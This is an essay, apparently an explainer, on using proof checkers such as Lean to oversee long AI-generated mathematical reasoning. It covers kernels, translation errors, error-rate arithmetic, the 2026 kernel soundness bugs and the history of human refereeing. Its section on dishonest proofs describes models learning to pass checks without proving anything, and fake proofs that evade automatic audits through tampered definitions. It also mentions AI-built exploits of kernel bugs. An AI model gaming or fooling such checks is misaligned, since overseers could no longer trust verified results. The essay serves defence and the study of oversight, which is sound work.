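# Can mechanical proof checking supply trustworthy oversight of long model reasoning?

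## What a proof checker does and what overseeing model reasoning requires

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from stated rules. Mathematicians have used such programs for decades, mostly to confirm theorems that somebody had already proved on paper. AI models now write arguments that can run to thousands of pages, some of which settle questions that no person had settled, and nobody has time to read them all. A proof checker could also check these arguments, provided they are written in a form it accepts. Whether it can replace a human reader depends on what it checks and what the reader wanted to know.

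### From an ordinary sentence to a checked proof

The usual tool is a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. People write statements and proofs in a formal language, and the software checks them. Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2013, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes it as the most widely used proof assistant (the foundation helps fund Lean). Rewriting an informal statement or proof in a formal language is called formalization. Doing this by hand can take months or even years, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, because the language allows no variation and every term needs an exact definition. When an AI system does the rewriting, it is called autoformalization.

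Take a very small piece of reasoning: "a > b and b > c, so a > c." A human reader fills in a good deal here without noticing. The letters stand for numbers, the claim is about all such numbers, and ">" has its usual meaning. In Lean the author has to spell this out:

```lean
theorem chain (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a > b) (h₂ : b > c) : a > c
```

The symbol ℝ means the real numbers, `h₁` and `h₂` label the two assumptions, and the conclusion follows the last colon. The same statement can be written with `∀`, which means "for every": `∀ a b c : ℝ, a > b → b > c → a > c`. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the official tutorial, introduces this sign together with relations. Both forms are only statements, and a proof goes after `:=`.

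```lean
theorem chain (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a > b) (h₂ : b > c) : a > c :=
  lt_trans h₂ h₁
```

Here `lt_trans` is the library theorem that if x < y and y < z, then x < z. In Lean, a > b means b < a, so `h₂` gives c < b and `h₁` gives b < a. Applying the theorem to them proves c < a, which is the same as a > c.

The library theorem also needs a proof. A Lean community tutorial on relations gives one for orderings in general, in about ten short steps. It defines "a strictly precedes b" as "a precedes or equals b, and a is not b". From the two assumptions, it first derives that a precedes or equals c. It then has to rule out that a equals c. If it did, c would precede or equal b. Since b also precedes or equals c, b and c would be equal, which contradicts the second assumption. Few people would write this argument out, but a formal proof has to contain it somewhere.

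### The kernel, the axioms and the library

A proof assistant's kernel decides whether a proof is acceptable. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) describes Lean's kernel as a small program, open to independent audit, that implements the rules of a logic and has little built-in knowledge of mathematics. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by comparing types. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to building your own checker, describes the central test, in which the kernel works out which statement the proof object establishes and then requires that it agree, by definition, with the statement the author declared. For `chain`, the object establishes c < a and the declared a > c unfolds to c < a, so the theorem passes.

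Now suppose that the author had drawn the wrong conclusion:

```lean
theorem chain_wrong (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a > b) (h₂ : b > c) : c > a :=
  lt_trans h₂ h₁
```

The proof still establishes c < a, but the declared conclusion now unfolds to a < c, so Lean stops with an error. A different proof would not help because the statement is false. When a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1, both assumptions hold but a < c does not.

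Lean also rejects a true statement that comes with a bad proof, so a rejection alone does not show that a claim is false. To show that, somebody has to prove the claim's negation, and here the numbers 3, 2 and 1 are enough. Lean can do this by itself for some simple claims. For example, when a user uses the `decide` procedure to try to prove that 1 ≠ 1, it reports that the proposition is false. For harder claims, a system may find neither a proof nor a refutation, which leaves the step inconclusive.

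Proofs rely on earlier theorems, which rely in turn on definitions and on axioms, the statements a system accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, they make two propositions equal when each implies the other, allow the choice of an element from any non-empty collection, and let equivalent objects count as equal once they are grouped together. Typing `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom its proof depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends checking this list because an author can leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, and a gap in the theorem's proof or in any result it depends on appears there as an extra axiom.

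Most of the earlier theorems come from Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics for Lean. Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions. An author who needs a standard fact about real numbers can usually cite it from the library. The kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the final statement form the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what it seems to mean.

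### Why checking is easier than finding

To prove `chain`, somebody had to think of `lt_trans`, out of a couple of hundred thousand candidates, and give it the two assumptions in the right order. The kernel only has to confirm that `lt_trans`, applied to those assumptions, proves the statement. The gap between the work of finding a proof and the work of checking it is much larger for a proof of a thousand steps, because the searcher has to make a choice at every step and may learn only much later that an early one can't lead to a proof, while the checker receives the choices already made.

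It also follows that nobody needs to trust the search. *What is the kernel?* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on the de Bruijn criterion: if a proof assistant, however complicated, produces a final proof in a small core language, then bugs in the search don't matter and only the checker for that language has to be trusted. In this respect a language model is another search procedure. Even if it guessed, copied or reasoned badly, a proof that passes is as good as any other. The kernel itself can still have bugs, but it is small enough for outsiders to write rival versions, and several have. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which runs such checkers over the whole of Mathlib (112 million lines in its exported form), the fastest finishes in 63 seconds.

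That figure is for proofs that are already formal. Models do most of their reasoning in ordinary language.

### How long model reasoning has become

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The programmer Ronacher explains that developers train the model to write this reasoning in a scratchpad, which contains ordinary text. A chain of thought differs from a finished proof mainly in being less tidy, since it can include false starts that the model later drops.

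Some of the length is probably unavoidable. *Reasoning about Reasoning* shows theoretically that certain problems require a reasoning chain at least as long as the problem's description. In its experiments, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned longer on larger inputs and made mistakes when forced to think less. They also often wrote far more than they needed to.

By the spring of 2026, an internal OpenAI model had produced hundreds of pages of logic and calculation on a single problem, a famous question about distances between points in the plane, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. In September, OpenAI set a group of agents, models that work on a task over many steps, on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. They reached their resolution about 88 hours after the first agent started, according to the company's account quoted in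 Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On October 6, papers on 372 open problems appeared together. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average effort at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that those three hours amount to 1 to 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per result, though they stress that the estimate is rough. By the rule of thumb in Thompson (2026), *Output per frontier AI model*, a book of 100,000 words is 133,000 tokens, so one result corresponds to about 7 to 150 books. At 250 words a minute, which is comfortable for a novel but much too fast for number theory, reading that much for just one of the 372 results would take 50 to 1,000 hours.

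Skimming a long argument is a poor substitute for checking every step. When OpenAI (2026) announced the result about points in the plane, it remarked that a long argument works only if the reasoning holds together from beginning to end. Suppose an argument needs 1,000 steps, each step is right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent. The chance that every step is right is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. With 5,000 steps, it falls below 1%. These numbers are only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and models catch some of their own. Still, a reader who samples a few pages and finds them sound has learned little about whether the whole argument is right.

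Outsiders often could not read the model's full reasoning even if they had the time. OpenAI released an abridged chain of thought for the May result and ten summaries of reasoning for the October results. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) excluded GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash from its comparison because their interfaces supply only summaries of the reasoning.

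### What an overseer wants to know

The overseer here is the person who has to decide whether to rely on a model's work. An overseer will want to know whether the conclusion is true, and for someone who wants to use a theorem, that may be all that matters.

Other overseers need to find the first wrong step. A developer who trains a model on its own reasoning wants to correct the error where it arose, and a mathematician who hopes to repair a failed proof wants to know how much of it is still valid. In a chain of thought, the relevant step is the first wrong one that the conclusion depends on, because an idea that the model tried and then abandoned does no harm.

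Overseers also have to judge whether the model is competent and honest enough to be trusted with the task, including the next task of the same kind, which no one will check as closely. A single argument is at most one piece of evidence for that judgment.

These aims are distinct even in the toy example. A model might write "a > b and b > c, so c > a" and then, a page later, misread its own line and conclude that a is the larger of the two. The two errors cancel, so the conclusion is true, but the first wrong step is still visible, and an overseer who saw it would hesitate to trust this model with anything important.

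### Two ways to use a checker

Using a checker on informal reasoning always takes three steps. A person or model translates a piece of informal text into a formal statement, a person or program looks for a proof of that statement, and the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. The two main approaches differ in what they put through these steps.

Step-level verification checks each step of the informal argument separately. A translator writes the step as a formal conclusion and the earlier lines it relies on as assumptions. Software then tries to prove or refute that the conclusion follows. For simple steps, this software is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas, often with arithmetic, can all hold at once. To test "so a > c", the solver receives a > b, b > c and the denial of a > c. No numbers satisfy all three, so the step is valid. If the model wrote "so c >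 a", the solver receives the same assumptions with the denial of c > a. It finds that a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1 satisfy all three and returns these values as a counterexample, so the overseer can see which step failed.

*ProofSketcher* (2026) describes a variant that requires less translation. The model writes a structured sketch of its argument instead of a full proof, and a kernel expands the sketch into obligations, the small claims that still need proof. The model does not have to be trusted, but the kernel does, as do the programs that check certificates, the evidence that outside solvers must supply with their answers.

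The goal of end-to-end formalization is a complete formal proof of the conclusion, built from axioms and library results. The steps of the informal text are ignored or used only as hints. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), on a project that carries machine-checked mathematics into hardware design, takes this approach to its logical conclusion. The human never reviews a proof, and asks only whether it checked and whether the statement is the intended one. This works very well for an overseer who wants to know whether the conclusion is true, but much less well for one who wants to find the first wrong step. In the example of the two canceling slips, an end-to-end system would prove a > c by `lt_trans` and the kernel would accept the proof, but the incorrect line "so c > a" would remain in the informal text, unflagged.

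Step-level verification can in principle serve both aims, since a conclusion follows if every step leading to it does. But it has to succeed on every step, including the vague ones. Either method can support trust in the model by adding to its track record, but neither can establish that the model will do as well on unchecked work.

### What a person still has to read

"The kernel only checks proofs, not statements," as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it. A slip of one letter in the toy example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that the translator writes the second assumption as b > a instead of b > c:

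```lean
theorem chain_slip (a b c : ℝ) (h₁ : a > b) (h₂ : b > a) : c > a :=
  absurd h₂ (lt_asymm h₁)
```

Lean correctly accepts this, because no numbers satisfy both assumptions and anything follows from a contradiction, including the false conclusion that Lean refused before. The list of axioms looks normal. Only a person who reads the first line and compares it with the intended claim will see that the theorem applies to no numbers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports a similar case from a formalization in kinetic theory, the physics of gases. Lean accepted a statement that held trivially because a class of functions it referred to contained only the zero function. A human reviewer caught the problem.

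With end-to-end formalization, people need to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), about a theorem in geometry, comes with 1,945,081 lines of Lean and does not treat line-by-line inspection as a realistic or even meaningful test. It says people must instead check that the definitions match the intended geometry, that the theorem has the right assumptions and applies to the right range of objects, that conventions agree with one another, and that any imported or generated code comes from where it should. These checks require an expert. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) likewise leaves the formal derivation to the kernel and the meaning of the proposition to people.

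Step-level verification gives the reader more to check, because every step has its own formal statement and each of them could be wrong. An argument with 1,000 steps has 1,000 translations to compare with the original, and a person who compares them all has more or less read the argument. In practice the overseer has to rely on the translator, which is usually another model. If the translator corrects an error, for example by rendering the mistaken "so c > a" as a > c, the step passes and the overseer doesn't see the error.

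## What a passed check guarantees, and how reliable the checkers are

A proof checker is sound if it accepts a proof only when the conclusion follows from the axioms. A sound checker may still reject valid proofs. The usual test of soundness is whether anyone can get the checker to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that no consistent system can prove. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one accepted proof of `False` would let them prove any claim and its negation.

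For a checker to be sound, its axioms and rules must be consistent and the program must implement them correctly. Carneiro, in *Lean4Lean*, cites his earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory plus some assumptions about very large infinite sets is consistent. That proof predates Lean 4 and does not fully cover the features Lean 4 added. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove that a statement of second-order arithmetic, a language for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in the extended set theory. Anyone who trusts that set theory has little reason to doubt Lean's logic, so the main doubt is whether the program implements it correctly.

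### Two designs for a small checker

Under the de Bruijn criterion, people need to trust only the small program that checks finished proofs. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course page from Peano Lab, compares two classic ways to build this trusted core. In the LCF design, which Isabelle and the HOL family use, a theorem is a protected kind of data that only a few trusted functions can create. All other code must call those functions to produce a theorem, and the system can discard the proof once the theorem exists. In the proof-term design, which Lean and Rocq use, the system writes out the whole proof as an object, and a separate checker reads it. Anyone with the object can check it years later with a different program.

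### How checked lemmas combine

The kernel checks each lemma in a long formal proof separately. This is enough because the lemmas can be ordered so that each uses only earlier ones. The first rests on the axioms alone, so it is true if they are. The second rests on the axioms and the first, and so on up to the theorem. So if the checker is sound, later lemmas are as secure as the first, however long the proof is.

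The argument fails if the dependencies form a cycle. Adding 1 to each side of 1 = 2 gives 2 = 3, and subtracting 1 from each side of 2 = 3 gives 1 = 2. Both derivations are correct, but each "lemma" is false and is derived only from the other. The argument also fails if there is a gap, such as a lemma that nobody proved, or one that was proved for positive numbers but used for all numbers.

Lean rules out cycles by letting each theorem refer only to earlier ones, and an unproved lemma shows up in the list of axioms. A step-level system working on informal text has to do this bookkeeping itself, or it could pass every step of an argument that doesn't prove its conclusion. If it confirms that line 73 follows from lines 12 and 40, it still has to check that those lines passed, that neither relies on line 73, and that neither depends on an assumption the model made only for the sake of contradiction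 and has since dropped.

### The arithmetic of long chains

If an argument has n steps and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then every step is right with probability (1 − p)^n. This formula gives the 37% for 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%.

If a checker examines every step but misses a share m of the wrong ones, and somebody correctly repairs the rest, each step ends up wrong with probability pm, and the whole argument is right with probability (1 − pm)^n. If the checker misses 10% of errors, this is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. If the overseer instead discards every argument with a flagged step, about 41% of the arguments pass, and about 90% of those are right.

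With p at 0.1%, the chance that every step is right works out as follows:

| Steps | No checking | Checker misses 10% of errors | Checker misses 1% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

The same numbers recur because, for small error rates, the result depends almost entirely on the product npm. If a checker misses a tenth as large a share of errors, an argument can be ten times as long and a pass will justify the same confidence.

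Real errors are not independent. A model that misunderstands a definition may get ten steps wrong because of it. Suppose errors still average one per 1,000 steps but always come in groups of ten. Then only about one 1,000-step argument in ten contains any errors, and the chance that an unchecked argument is error-free rises from 37% to about 90%. However errors depend on one another, the chance of a correct argument is at least 1 − npm, where n is the number of steps, p is the error rate per step, and m is the share of errors the checker misses. This holds because the probability of at least one undetected error is never more than the sum of the probabilities for each step. With a checker that misses 10% of errors, this minimum is 90% for 1,000 steps, almost the same as if errors were independent. For 5,000 steps it is 50%, compared with 61% if errors were independent.

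The floor holds only if m is right for the errors that actually occur. Measuring m by planting errors in sound arguments and counting how many the checker catches can give the wrong value when the translator is the same kind of model as the author. The translator may then share the author's misunderstandings and read a wrong step just as the author meant it. Suppose 5% of arguments rest on such a misunderstanding. Those arguments pass however well the checker does on planted errors, and running the same translator again will not help.

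### Translation and the size of the miss rate

A wrong step gets through only if the kernel accepts an invalid proof or the translator turns the step into a different statement that happens to be valid. Kernel failures are rare, so m mostly measures translator errors, which improving the kernel does not reduce.

With end-to-end formalization, the error rate p of the informal text no longer matters, and the remaining risk is a mistake in the final statement or in a definition behind it. Suppose the statement depends on 20 new definitions, and a model translates each of these 21 items wrongly with probability 1%. The probability that all 21 are right is then 0.99^21, or about 81%. That is too low to rely on, but an expert can raise it by reading the 21 items carefully. Definitions that come from Mathlib have also had many other users, who would probably have noticed if one of them behaved strangely.

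### Why some steps stay inconclusive

In 1936 Church and Turing independently showed that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Gödel had shown a few years earlier that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic, with axioms a program can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. A step-level system will therefore always have steps it cannot settle, although in practice it usually runs out of time long before it reaches these limits.

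Similarly, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, describes the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition as "sound but incomplete". Any equality the test accepts is true, but it sometimes misses a true one. The Lean Kernel Arena has a separate category of 30 corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject, and good checkers do disagree about them.

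Other steps are inconclusive because they are vague. For example, "The remaining cases are similar" can't be translated into a formal statement until somebody decides which cases remain and what they are similar to.

Every way of handling these inconclusive steps has a drawback. Suppose that 5% of the steps in a 1,000-step argument are inconclusive. Reading all 50 at ten minutes each would take a person more than eight hours. If the overseer accepts them without review, the miss rate rises from 10% to 14.5%, and the chance that the argument is right falls from about 90% to about 87%. The 87% is probably too high, because the steps that software can't settle are likely to include the hard ones, where authors also make mistakes. If the overseer counts every inconclusive step as a failure, almost no argument of this length will pass, however good it is.

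End-to-end formalization does not allow that choice. If even one step is unresolved, the theorem is not yet proved, so the prover must close the gap, perhaps with an argument that is not in the informal text.

### The record before 2026

If a bug lets the kernel accept a proof of `False`, the kernel can be used to certify any statement. A wrong step in an argument is different because the conclusion may still be true.

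All three major proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Paulson (2026) says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had a few, more than the simpler HOL Light and HOL4 but far fewer than "certain other systems". Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Carneiro attributes Rocq's periodic problems to the many interacting features in its kernel. A Rocq forum post, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* (Coq is Rocq's old name), mentions a bug in fast evaluation code that once allowed a proof of `False` with no extra axioms.

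Lean began partly as a reaction to this. Its designers wanted a leaner kernel, and nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3 during its entire release history. Lean 4 was an almost complete rewrite, but the developers kept the old kernel and extended it to make it faster. The extended kernel had some soundness bugs, one of which Carneiro found while trying to prove that a kernel was correct. *Lean4Lean* concludes that developers need a process that catches mistakes, because studying an older system's mistakes and resolving to do better isn't enough. The three main processes are testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification.

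### Checking a proof that may be dishonest

These bugs hardly matter for a proof written in good faith, since an honest author is very unlikely to stumble on one. But developers may reward a language model for every proof that passes, and it may then learn to pass without proving anything. A successful compile is therefore weak evidence that the theorem has been proved, so Lean users have added several further checks.

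The simplest is an axiom audit, which compares the axioms behind a theorem with Lean's three standard ones. Rocq has an equivalent, and the forum post recommends running it automatically and refusing any project that contains an unfinished proof or an axiom outside an approved list. Replay goes further by rechecking the stored proof with the kernel in a fresh process, where code in the original file cannot interfere. A tool called comparator combines these ideas. Someone the overseer trusts writes the intended statement in a file, and comparator confirms that the submitted theorem has the same statement and uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the release notes in The Lean Language Reference, calls comparator the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs.

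An overseer can also run a different kernel. The main alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

Each of these checks catches something different. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files, all of which compile. One is genuine, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. An axiom audit exposes two of the fakes, and replay exposes a third. The other three pass every automatic check, including nanoda, because their proofs are valid but their definitions or notation have been tampered with. Catching them requires a person to read the statement and its definitions.

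These checks help only if somebody runs them. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Five weeks later, nobody had tested that code systematically.

### The bugs of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models became good enough to find kernel bugs, and within about a month they found several. On July 22 the Lean developers released a fix for one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, but only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already subvert the check in cruder ways, and the bug did not affect comparator.

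The next bug was more serious. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. It contained no visible gaps. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and put out a corrected release the same day, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

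The cause was a missing check in the code for one complex kind of data type. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and that the underlying theory was fine. An ordinary proof could not have triggered the bug, because Lean's front end rejects the malformed input before it reaches the kernel. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that comparator did not protect against it in this case.

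Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, but the copy was a week old and still had a bug that Jeremy Chen had reported and the maintainers had just fixed. That bug was unrelated to the one in the official kernel, and the false proof exploited both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

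Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists kernel fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without an outside kernel. Another release on August 21 fixed two more bugs that could allow a proof of `False`. OpenAI's internal models had found one of these, and an agent had built two separate exploits from it. The same release repaired a memory fault and replaced an old version of an arithmetic library that could give wrong results in rare cases. Neither of these problems was in the kernel's own logic, but a kernel's reliability depends on the software it runs on, so that software is also part of the trusted base.

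### Simpler kernels or more of them

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, published his essay on July 30, two days after the Collatz fix. He argues that kernels such as Lean's contain too much. In set theory, or in the simple type theory behind HOL Light, the kernel assumes a handful of primitive principles, and people construct recursive functions and elaborate data types from them outside the kernel. Paulson admits that this work is extremely tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot cause a contradiction, since the kernel still checks everything that comes out of it. Lean and Rocq build such features into the kernel instead, and Paulson points out that several of Rocq's soundness bugs came from these built-in features. He had heard a rumor that the Lean bug did too, and de Moura's postmortem confirms it.

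Paulson also sees little value in a second checker. Systems in the LCF tradition don't have to store proofs, which saves much memory. The main reason to store them is to let an independent program recheck them, and Paulson knew of no case where such a program had caught a soundness error that the original kernel missed. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or, best of all, Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness.

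De Moura points out that someone submitting a false proof can bypass Lean's front end by writing the compiled file directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process, which it can do because Lean stores the proof as an object that can be handed over. De Moura also reads the Collatz episode differently, arguing that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs and that an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it.

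The evidence since July 30 favors de Moura on whether second checkers catch anything. Nanoda catches all the further mistakes that OpenAI's system had found by August 1, and both exploits that its agent built later that month. However, these were attacks by people looking for bugs, not theorems that anyone had believed.

The same weeks also showed that the kernels are less independent than they look. Nanoda accepted one of the false proofs behind the August 21 fixes, and Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported that part of its code from the official kernel. Multiplying two kernels' error rates is also the wrong way to estimate how often both will fail when a model searches for a proof with the right flaw for each. If each kernel lets through one bad proof in a million, both would let through one in a trillion only if their errors were independent. Paulson's complaint about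 size is also relevant, because everyone who writes a new kernel for Lean has to implement the same complicated rules and may well make the same mistakes.

### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers are now pursuing all three of Carneiro's remedies. One is testing, for which they have the Lean Kernel Arena. By late November it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, including checkers written in COBOL and in TeX, a typesetting language. The tests include 97 invalid proofs, many of them modeled on known bugs. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97, while nine checkers accept at least one. A perfect score is reassuring about known bugs but is little evidence that a checker has no undiscovered ones.

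Reimplemented kernels have become easy to use. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that, since October, a single Lean command rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer.

The idea of verifying a proof checker predates con-leche, the first Lean kernel with a consistency proof. The thesis *A self-verifying theorem prover* starts from a checker simple enough for people to confirm its soundness by reading it, then builds up through a series of stronger checkers to an eleventh. Claude wrote and verified con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel as a source of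 contradictions. The verified kernel is no slower than the official one, needing about 0.69 times as many instructions to check Mathlib.

The proof still assumes that the set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so the new kernel's guarantee depends partly on the old one. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two compilers are unlikely to share a fault, so a false proof is unlikely to pass both kernels. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be complete within months. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean, which is a step in Paulson's direction.

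Size may be the harder problem. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines of code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, another recent project has more than 50 million, and some people in the Lean community are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura concedes that the current way of running outside kernels, which exports the whole development and checks it from the beginning, does not scale to projects of this size. The developers are working on more compact exports and on checkers that process only what has changed.

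## How human referees have found and missed errors in long proofs

Most published mathematics has never been checked with a proof assistant. Its main protection against error is refereeing, in which a journal editor asks an expert to read a submitted paper and advise on whether to publish it. After publication, any further scrutiny comes from readers. Referees and readers are good at finding some kinds of error and poor at finding others, and a mechanical check is worth having only if it improves on their record.

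### Five long proofs

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Kempe removed one country, colored the rest, and then swapped colors in parts of the map until a color was free for the missing country. When that country has five neighbors, the method may need two swaps. Either swap is safe alone, but the first can break the chain of countries that kept the second from spreading too far. Percy Heawood noticed this in 1890, eleven years after the proof was published, and gave a map on which the method fails. Kempe could not repair the proof, but Heawood used the same idea to prove that five colors are enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976, using a computer to work through the cases.

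A referee found the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem much sooner. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent the summer going through part of it and emailing Wiles whenever a step was unclear. The sociologist Greiffenhagen, who studies mathematical refereeing, recounts that Wiles could easily answer most of these questions, but one exposed a fundamental flaw about two months after the announcement. Katz had missed it earlier, when Wiles presented the proof in a lecture course. Wiles, working with Richard Taylor, took another year to find a replacement for the faulty part, in September 1994.

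Mathematicians can also go on believing a false theorem for years after someone refutes it. In 1989 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a claimed proof of Alexander Grothendieck's idea connecting ∞-groupoids and homotopy types, two kinds of mathematical object. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that their main result could not be true. In *Univalent Foundations*, a talk about his move to proof assistants, Voevodsky (2014) recalls that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson had a counterexample but could not identify the wrong step in their proof, so it was unclear which paper was wrong. Other researchers avoided the theorem, but nobody pressed Kapranov and Voevodsky about it. Voevodsky believed it until the fall of 2013, 24 years after publication and 15 years after the counterexample.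 The theorem was false as stated, though Grothendieck's broader idea survives in other forms.

Theproof classifying the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, runs to more than 10,000 pages across many papers. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but it relied on a long manuscript by Geoffrey Mason about "quasithin" groups, which are small in a certain technical sense. Mason had neither finished nor published the manuscript, and specialists who studied it found a serious gap. Journal referees could not have caught the gap, because no journal had ever received a complete proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with a new proof of about 1,200 pages.

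The referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had the complete proof but could not finish checking it. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales submitted his proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and some three gigabytes of computer code and data. The journal appointed a panel of twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify the computer calculations and had run out of energy. They had found no error that threatened the result. The 99% was a statement of their confidence, which nobody could have measured. The *Annals* published the proof in 2005, and Hales's Flyspeck project later confirmed the theorem with a formal proof.

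### What a referee does

Referees seldom read every line. For an article published in 2024, Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, mostly journal editors, and collected about 100 referee reports. The interviewees spent an average of eight to ten hours on a paper, though one said 50 hours was not unusual. Most journals ask for only one report because a second would take too much work.

A referee usually starts with the outline of the argument and then looks for the few places where the difficulty must be. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, knowing from experience that the hard part had to be there. Referees read such places closely and skip much of what looks routine. Another interviewee read the first part of a 34-page paper very carefully and believed the second because it was plausible.

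Referees also know from experience where earlier attempts went wrong and how much a given technique can prove. If a theorem seems too strong for the method, they look for the step that claims too much. They can also test the theorem on special cases with known answers, which may show that it is false without showing where the proof fails. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) cites the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who describes the referee's job as becoming convinced that the paper's methods are powerful enough to prove its main results. Judging the methods this way is efficient for rejecting a proof that could never have worked, but much less effective for catching a slip in a lemma that looks routine.

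The problems referees find are usually gaps, where they can't see how one line leads to the next, and rarely outright mistakes. They ask the author to explain the gap, and the author may fill it with a few sentences or discover a real problem, as Wiles did. Sometimes neither side can convince the other. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and eventually learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake. Such a gap is the human equivalent of an inconclusive step, except that a referee can usually ask the author about it.

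When Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove surveyed a small group of editors for *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010), only about half thought that referees should check all the proofs in detail. The article also quotes the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thinks that for most papers the referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems fine.

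### Why a trusted author goes unchecked

Voevodsky was frightened by another of his errors, in a paper he wrote in 1992–93. The paper became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered the error only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma was beyond repair, but a weaker and more complicated one was enough for all the applications. A corrected version appeared in 2006.

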